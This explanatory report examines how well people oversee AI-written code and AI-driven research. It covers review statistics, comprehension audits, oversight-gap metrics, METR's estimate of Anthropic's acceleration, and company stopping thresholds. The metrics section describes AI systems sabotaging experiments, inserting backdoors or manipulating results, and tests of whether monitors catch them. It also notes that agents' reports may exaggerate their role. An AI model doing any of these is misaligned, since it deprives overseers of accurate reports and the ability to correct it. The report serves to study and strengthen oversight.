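The comment rate may have fallen because reviewers spread the same effort over more code, so the fall alone does not show that they became less careful. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level, close to what the study found.

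The measure has other weaknesses. Line counts include machine-generated files, which people have little reason to comment on. Review summaries do not count as comments, and AI reviewers may have taken over routine remarks. Many pull requests without traces of AI probably involved it, because some tools leave no record. The mix of repositories also changed, though 332 that were active in every quarter showed a similar fall.

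Other studies of open-source projects have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those from people, although all five agents' work was merged faster. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and contributors with no ownership of the code got faster approval for such work than core members did. The higher comment averages and the lack of reviews are compatible if a minority of pull requests attract long discussions and the rest get none.

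### How developers review an agent's work

Statistics on comments and approvals don't show how reviewers spend their time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before an agent wrote any code. They listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it, and divided the job into small tasks they could test separately. They rarely watched agents work and relied mainly on checking the finished code.

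That check was hard because they hadn't written the code themselves. One developer wanted to make a change as small as a font size and spent a long time working out how the code did it. Asking the agent for a correction often meant reviewing everything again, since it might have changed other parts as well. To save time, the developers used four shortcuts, each with a weakness:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
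|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Skim the code, summaries and explanations | A serious fault can look like ordinary code |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar tools and languages | The reviewer knows too little to notice a mistake |

One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Company statistics would count this as a full human review. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when both agents agreed, although AI models can make the same errors.

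Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers also varied how closely they reviewed code. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about supervising an agent that works alone for days.

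### Skills that fade without practice

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervision can become harder as automation improves. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automate a process because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

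Manual skills fade without practice, and operators come to understand a process only by using what they know and seeing the results. When an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than normal from someone with less practice. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

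Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In code review, an approval without comment has the same weakness. In a later paper that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits her with predicting problems that went on to cause accidents.

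Recent experiments have tested part of this argument on programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library, Trio, with or without AI help. According to Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who already used Python every week. They wrote two features with Trio, then took a quiz.

The group with AI scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and on average it did not finish significantly faster. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. AI use impaired understanding of concepts, code reading and debugging, which are the skills a reviewer needs. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it do the work, but participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed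 in other ways.

Access to AI can either improve or impair learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among those who used the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, help from AI reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. All these trials measured learning over a short period, and none tested whether experienced engineers lose their ability to review code after years of letting AI write it.

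Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. In a software team, engineers could write some changes themselves and practise finding faults in code from past failures. She also argued that if a person must check a machine's decisions in detail, the machine has to use methods and a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For code review, that would mean slowing the pipeline to a pace reviewers can follow.

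### How a comprehension audit works

Approving a change does not show that the reviewer understood it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must show an auditor that they understand it.

An audit covers a whole contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A single contribution may include hundreds of code changes. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI wrote.

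The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, with access to its code and records. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, new or apparently under-reviewed. They study the work before telling the team. They can decide that a meeting is unnecessary and explain why in a report, but they must go ahead with any audit chosen at random.

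The team gets short notice of the meeting, so that members have little time to learn what they should already know. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles an oral examination. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

Each important point needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made along the way, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

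**Grades and consequences.** The auditors write a report with one of these results:

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer adequately on every important point | Optional advice |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part | A named manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or weak answers across an important area | A pause in development and in releases that depend on the work, including internal use, until auditors verify the repair |
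| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions until it does |

After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release systems and has to withdraw the affected releases. The company must not punish individuals for a poor result, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

The team can appeal the result to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to prepare. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

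Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software tests versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. The team leader tells the auditors that the ranking excludes test runs that stop early, but a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, although a person had reviewed every pull request and all the automated tests had passed. In a second invented case, an engineer can't explain an odd result but understands what was done, and the team passes with advice to be more rigorous.

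### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the auditors choose at random, the chance that none of *n* audits finds a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a chance *d* of finding at least one, they need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = d

which gives

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding a failure,

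n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) ≈ 16.01

so they need 17 audits. The number rises quickly when failures are rarer:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose at random, that failures are independent, and that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60% of failures, the effective rate in the first row falls from 25% to 15%, and a 99% chance requires 29 audits. Failures may also cluster in a few teams that have stopped reading their agents' code. Repeated audits of the same team then add less information than the formula implies, so it helps to spread audits across the company.

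Audits can also find one failure and miss many others. Suppose a company completes 400 contributions in a quarter, and 100 of them would fail. Seventeen audits would identify about four of those, leaving the other 96 in use. The audits could show that the problem was widespread, but they would not replace the review of individual changes.

Even if all 17 audits find no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level. Auditors looking for rarer failures can use warning signs to choose cases, but the results then no longer give a fair estimate of the failure rate across the whole company.

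### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a first trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of work by expert auditors and 150 hours by the company's staff, not counting training and setting up access. That is about 45 auditor-hours per audit. Those 1,000 hours would be enough for 3,000 careful code reviews at 20 minutes each, assuming the same people could do them.

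The expense of audits is easier to justify if expecting one changes how everyone works. Bodkin and colleagues think it will, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. It is unknown whether occasional audits would have that effect on AI researchers.

Teams might also rehearse their answers. Short notice and unscripted follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. But an AI assistant can quickly explain unfamiliar code and write convincing records. If a team can learn everything important in two days, the company can at least recover its understanding, but the team may still have approved the work without understanding it.

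No company has yet tried the full procedure, so nobody knows how reliably it would identify teams that don't understand their work. In the proposed trial, two auditors would grade each team separately and should agree at least 90% of the time, though agreement would not prove them right. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with no failures could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy. One way to tell which would be to question some people about work they had no part in, since a useful audit should fail most of them.

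The more basic objection is that good tests make it unnecessary for people to understand the code. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study argued that people could treat the code as a black box if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the software should do. This is reasonable when separate code can check the complete result, as in circle packing.

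Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review can adequately replace human understanding. Their argument is strongest for changes whose effects no test fully covers, such as a new way of training a model. However, a team can understand its work and still make errors of scientific judgement, and the audits deliberately pass such teams.

Even a team that treats its programs as black boxes needs people who understand the tests. In the open-source projects that skipped some reviews, agents' changes to tests were more than twice as likely as their bug fixes to go unreviewed.

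## Measuring how much is automated and how much is overseen

A company can automatically count its merged changes, but the count doesn't show whether people checked enough of them. To study this, Chan and colleagues treat the oversight gap as the difference between *oversight demand*, how much oversight a process needs, and *oversight achieved*, how much people provide. They also consider *oversight capacity*, the ability to provide oversight, which depends on people's expertise, time and tools.

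Suppose checking a month's work from a research pipeline would take 1,000 hours, and qualified staff have 700 hours available but spend only 400. Of the 600 hours of checking left undone, 300 are beyond what staff had available and 300 were available but unused. Hours are a crude measure, because a reviewer who can't follow the work achieves little in an hour.

Chan and colleagues describe how automation could narrow or widen the gap:

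| Quantity | Could narrow the gap | Could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Capable systems may make fewer errors than people | More output needs checking, and each decision may have larger consequences |
| Capacity | Researchers have more free time, agents leave detailed logs, and AI tools help with checking | Companies employ fewer researchers, who lose hands-on knowledge and may find AI results harder to understand |
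| Oversight achieved | Constant monitoring is practical for agents, though not for people | People give agents instructions without supervising the work, or decide carelessly under time pressure |

Researchers might also spend the time they save making models more capable, which would further raise the demand for oversight. How much oversight is enough depends on the costs and risks that people accept, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than its level. A company can therefore show that its oversight gap is growing more easily than it can show that the gap is small.

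### Five measures of oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some estimate how much research AI could do or already does, for instance from benchmark scores or from the share of research spending that goes to computing. Five others bear closely on the oversight of everyday work:

| Metric | How a company collects it | What it tracks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A survey attached to the sign-off for training runs, releases and similar decisions | Demand and oversight achieved | At the time of the decision |
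| Researchers' time | Software that sorts on-screen work into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI output | Oversight achieved | Lags by days or weeks |
| Defects in AI output | Records of the review each sampled output received, and of any defects found, their severity and when they came to light | The gap itself | Lags, sometimes by months |
| Subversion incidents | Reports of AI systems trying to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate results | Demand | Lags |
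| Agents' permissions | A list of the actions agents may take and the human approval each one needs | Demand | Leads, because permission comes before use |

Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time such figures look worrying, there may be much less time to act. The permission list is the main exception, since a company has to change it before letting agents start training runs.

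Respondents to the survey on high-stakes decisions report whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and what oversight people exercised. Researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. For example, a manager who rewrites an agent's recommendation in their own words could report that AI only "provided analysis". Comparing a few answers with the agents' logs would expose this. The company also has to define which decisions count, and a team could avoid the survey by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

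Time spent on review can rise while the attention to each change falls. A researcher who spends 10 hours a week reviewing 20 changes gives each one 30 minutes. If AI raises the output to 90 changes and the researcher now spends 15 hours on review, each change gets 10 minutes. A report on time use would show a 50% increase in oversight. Time-tracking software also can't detect whether someone is reading the code on the screen, so staff who know their employer wants more review can raise their recorded hours by leaving a window open.

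Defect counts depend on how hard people look. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 changes have defects, that reviewers catch 30, and that monitoring after release finds 12 of the remaining 20. The company would report that reviewers missed 12 of 42 known defects, or 29%, while the true figure is 40%. If it monitored its released software less and found only 4 of the 20, the reported figure would fall to 12% with no improvement in the code or the reviews.

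Comparing defects at different levels of review can also mislead, because teams tend to review risky changes more closely. Closely reviewed changes may therefore have more defects after release than changes nobody reviewed. A company can remove this bias by choosing some changes for close review at random.

Incident counts also depend on detection, so they can stay flat while attempts rise if the monitor has become less effective. Another of the 14 metrics estimates the detection rate through a controlled test, in which researchers instruct an AI system to subvert the company's research and count how often the company's oversight systems detect it. However, a system that follows such instructions may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

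Companies also have to decide what counts as subversion. Chan and colleagues want each report to assess whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A company could lower its subversion count by attributing more cases to misunderstanding, so publishing both totals is safer.

A permission list describes policy, but practice may differ. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A list that requires approval for an action is more informative if the company also records how often managers grant exceptions and refuse requests, and how long approvals take.

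Chan and colleagues consider the decision survey, time tracking and permission lists the most practical starting points for companies that want to track oversight. Defect records measure the gap in oversight most directly, but they take the most work because staff have to agree on what a defect is, label which parts of an output AI produced, and wait for faults to appear. A company that starts with the easy measures will therefore learn more about its procedures than about the defects they miss.

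### What companies publish

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that its model Claude writes. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026. The Decoder reports that the share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and that the company's leaders put it above 90% when they include scripts and experimental code.

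The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much people contributed to the work. Two teams could both report 90% even if engineers on one specify every function and read everything the model writes, while on the other, agents choose the experiments and people approve the results without reading them.

The volume of code has the same limitation. Anthropic says its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower.

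Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to infer the effect on research from the eightfold increase in code. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that standard economic models all imply that a researcher's effective output more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed, and no one else had checked his mathematics.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that research output is

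(amount of code)^a × (everything else)^(1 − a)

where *a* is the importance of code. If code increases eightfold, everything else stays the same and *a* is one third, research output doubles. If *a* is one fifth, it rises by about 50%. If *a* is one third but half of the new code is padding, the useful amount has only quadrupled and research output rises by about 60%.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure research directly. On this index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans supervise this work, but the index doesn't record whether they could have explained it or found an error in it.

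Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If the same rater and method produced both figures, the low result in February suggests that the rater was not attributing much of people's work to Claude at that time. The result is weaker evidence about August, because agents were doing different tasks by then and their reports may have exaggerated their role. Independent reviewers could test the ratings by classifying a random sample of projects from both months.

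OpenAI has published more about individual tasks, including how often its agents succeed and how often people have to help. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. A success rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents work independently. For example, if agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks and people intervene in 35 of those, the agents complete 25 alone.

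A fall in interventions would be harder to interpret, because the agents might have improved or people might have stopped watching closely enough to notice when to intervene. Interventions also range from approving a purchase of computing time to replacing a flawed experiment, so a company could make its agents look more independent by recording only the largest ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to question forecasts based on METR's best-known chart. The chart shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. According to Naam, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. He uses little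 data from Anthropic because the company has not released similarly detailed figures.

Outsiders can't easily combine these figures. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on the automated share of research, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Companies also choose their own definitions. A company might overstate its automation to attract investors or, as Chan and colleagues note, understate it for fear of government intervention.

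None of the published figures measures whether anyone understood the work. The code share, the index and the success rate would all be the same even if nobody responsible for a project understood it. A comprehension audit could provide evidence of whether they did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

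The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems.) The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

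METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. An acceleration of 1.9 means that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. If it used to gain 10 points a year, it would now gain 19, or about two years of earlier progress in one. The estimates differ considerably:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
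|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers uncertainty within one method of analysis. The range across methods extends down to 1.1, which is close to no acceleration, so the evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it has doubled. METR suggests that the lower estimate of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

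METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 partly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Nobody outside the company can rerun the benchmarks on them without its permission.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic's progress would now be about 1.2 times its earlier rate.

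Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, they reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

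METR had already found that such estimates can be unreliable. In an experiment with open-source developers, METR (2026) couldn't tell whether AI had made newly recruited participants faster or slower, since the 95% interval included both. The experiment may have missed larger gains because its results didn't include some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) also criticised a survey of the company's staff for its small sample and coarse questions.

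The benchmark estimate could also be too high or too low. AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on open-ended work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 13 points a year instead of 10, a current rate of 19 would be only about 1.5 times as fast. But the estimate may be too low if further automation is already speeding up research in ways the benchmarks don't yet show.

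Readers can check only part of this reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine them.

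In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive if acceleration is itself dangerous, but the redactions mean the public has to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

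METR set out to measure the acceleration, AI's share of it and possible bottlenecks. Its findings suggest that the need for oversight is rising, because models are improving faster and each decision about them may matter more. The findings don't include an estimate of how much oversight Anthropic achieves.

### Whether AI is starting to develop its successors

Thezvi regards the assessment as evidence that full recursive self-improvement may be near. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Thezvi acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle.

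In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Weak recursion means a technology is an important input for making better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion means a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. The employee argues that METR found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

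One of the newsletter's arguments is that METR's result concerns "well-specified tasks", which people have probably specified. This is weaker than it sounds, because METR's phrase describes the tasks on which the models are improving, not who directs Anthropic's research. METR's interviews are better evidence for the newsletter's conclusion, because staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. However, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

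Hyperdimensional also points out that METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. Agents that write code, design experiments and produce training data use inference compute, the computing power for running finished models, which leading companies have increased enormously. This suggests that the speed-up depends on rising spending and could fade if spending stopped growing. It is still consistent with METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, since the AI assistants run on inference compute. According to the newsletter, sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised similar doubts about spending and criticised the lack of empirical rigour, which resulted partly from the redactions.

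METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether METR adequately considered the cost of inference.

The two sides differ less about the present than about what happens when people do only a small part of the work. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of research 20 times as fast as people, and that the remaining work takes as long as before. If the tasks happen one after another and nothing else limits progress, the overall speed-up is

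1 / ((1 − s) + s/20)

| Share done by AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 20 |

Increasing automation from 50% to 60% raises the speed by about a fifth, while increasing it from 90% to 100% nearly triples the speed. Chan and colleagues warn that progress might depend on one task that only people can do, such as choosing the research direction. Automating that task could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing the measured level of automation.

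A steady trend in the automation figures therefore can't show how near strong recursion is. If the remaining human tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones, the alarming extrapolations are reasonable. If they are much harder, progress could stay at about twice the old rate for years, or slow down. So far, the evidence fits the view that AI is an input to research that people direct. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

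Weak recursion can still widen the oversight gap, because a pipeline that doubles its output needs more checking even if people direct it and supply every idea. Hyperdimensional, which opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, argues that people must keep control "not just in name but in actual fact".

### Measures that are most informative together

Because each measure has its own blind spot, a company needs a few that expose one another's errors. Four would cover most of the problem:

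- what agents may do without approval, including exceptions, and their part in high-stakes decisions
- the share of planted faults that the company's reviews and monitors catch
- defects that later turn up in a random sample of accepted work
- the share of randomly chosen projects that pass a comprehension audit

Permissions show how much damage an agent's error could do, and planted faults show whether anyone is likely to notice it. Escaped defects are evidence of what got through. The audits show whether people understand the work well enough to deal with a fault that no test was designed to catch.

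A calculation shows why planted faults matter so much. Suppose that reviewers find 60 defects in 1,000 sampled outputs in each of two quarters, but that the share of planted faults they catch falls from 75% to 50%. If real defects are about as hard to find as planted ones, the outputs contained

first quarter: 60 / 0.75 = 80 defects, of which reviewers missed 20

second quarter: 60 / 0.50 = 120 defects, of which reviewers missed 60

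The number of missed defects has tripled while the number found has stayed the same. Other combinations are also more informative than a single figure:

| Change since the last quarter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents gain permissions, while escaped defects and the detection of planted faults stay level | Oversight is keeping up so far |
| Agents gain permissions and reviewers catch fewer planted faults | The gap is growing, even if few defects have come to light |
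| Escaped defects rise while detection stays level | Agents are making more errors, or their errors are of a kind that the planted faults don't resemble |
| Detection stays level but fewer projects pass an audit | Checks still catch familiar faults, but staff are losing the ability to handle new ones |

Output per reviewer helps interpret all four figures, because it shows when the same staff are responsible for much more work. Once these figures are available, the share of the company's code that AI writes adds little. A pipeline in which AI writes 95% of the code could be better overseen than one in which it writes 40%.

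Many companies will be reluctant to publish such results. Chan and colleagues rate defect and incident figures as moderately to highly sensitive, because the figures could expose weak oversight or specific vulnerabilities. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry, and that independent organisations help verify what companies report. For the four measures above, outside auditors could choose the random samples and plant the faults themselves, so that a company couldn't select work it expects to do well on.

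## Thresholds for stopping, and checks from outside the company

A company can measure its oversight gap carefully and still change nothing when the figures get worse. For the measurements to lead to action, it has to decide in advance what value triggers a response, who must respond, what that person must do, and what must be true before work resumes.

A stopping rule is more likely to work if it names who must act and sets a condition for resuming. For example, auditors might plant 100 faults in a pipeline's output every quarter. If reviewers catch fewer than 60, the head of research must switch off automatic merging within a day, and may switch it back on only after reviewers catch at least 75 of 100 new ones. If the rule named nobody, each manager could assume that another would act. Without a condition for resuming, the stop would probably end when a deadline approached, even if nobody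 knew why reviewers were missing faults.

The trigger also has to allow for chance. Reviewers who detect 65% of faults on average will catch fewer than 60 in about 12% of quarters, and the pipeline will stop unnecessarily. If they detect only 55% on average, the pipeline should stop, but it will keep running in the roughly 18% of quarters when they catch 60 or more. A company that worries more about missed stops can raise the trigger and accept more unnecessary stops.

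### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's published plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes one of the policy's thresholds as the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

The policy requires little at that point. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold, but neither step requires it to stop training.

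The policy used to be stricter. It required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

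The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the high level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that speed for several months. At the critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

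The table compares these rules with the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose:

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Required action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | A model reaches a capability threshold | Anthropic | Stop training | Certainty that the AI would be safe |
| Anthropic's policy since then | AI doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic | Pursue the goals on the roadmap | None, because work need not stop |
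| OpenAI's 2025 framework, critical level | A superhuman AI researcher, or a fivefold speed-up lasting months | OpenAI | Halt development | OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Comprehension audit (proposed) | A team can't explain a critical part of its work | Auditors | Pause the work and the releases that depend on it | Auditors verify the repair |

A company that improves its models twice as fast as before crosses Anthropic's threshold but is far below OpenAI's speed test. OpenAI's test also takes so long to confirm that three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before anyone could say the speed-up had lasted. The test for a superhuman researcher could give an earlier warning, but it is harder to measure whether a model meets it.

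### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's risk reports explain why it considers its models safe enough. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and judged the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

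METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised report in response to its review. It also recommended more leading indicators, measurements that give warning before a threshold is reached.

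By the next report, in August, the threshold was much closer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers that it had previously missed.

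The public report put the speed-up in progress at "less than a factor of 2", according to Rodriguez. METR analysed Anthropic's private figures and got 1.97. Both can be correct, but readers of the public version could not tell whether progress was 1.2 times as fast as before or almost at the threshold. METR read both versions and concluded, as quoted by ETV Bharat, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

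An estimate of 1.97 also doesn't establish that the true figure is below 2. The upper end of METR's 95% interval for the acceleration is about 1.5 times its central estimate. If Anthropic's figure had a similar margin of error, only a result below about 1.4 would have been good evidence that the company had not reached the threshold.

The definition also leaves open whether speed-ups from causes other than AI count towards the threshold. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone made progress only about 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold if other causes don't count. Rodriguez describes a different objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. One of Anthropic's recent models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord puts the acceleration at about 1.4. The safety researcher Buck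 Shlegeris replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which were just the part of its analysis that Anthropic did not redact.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, according to thezvi. Anthropic's own statements changed within days, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

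| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
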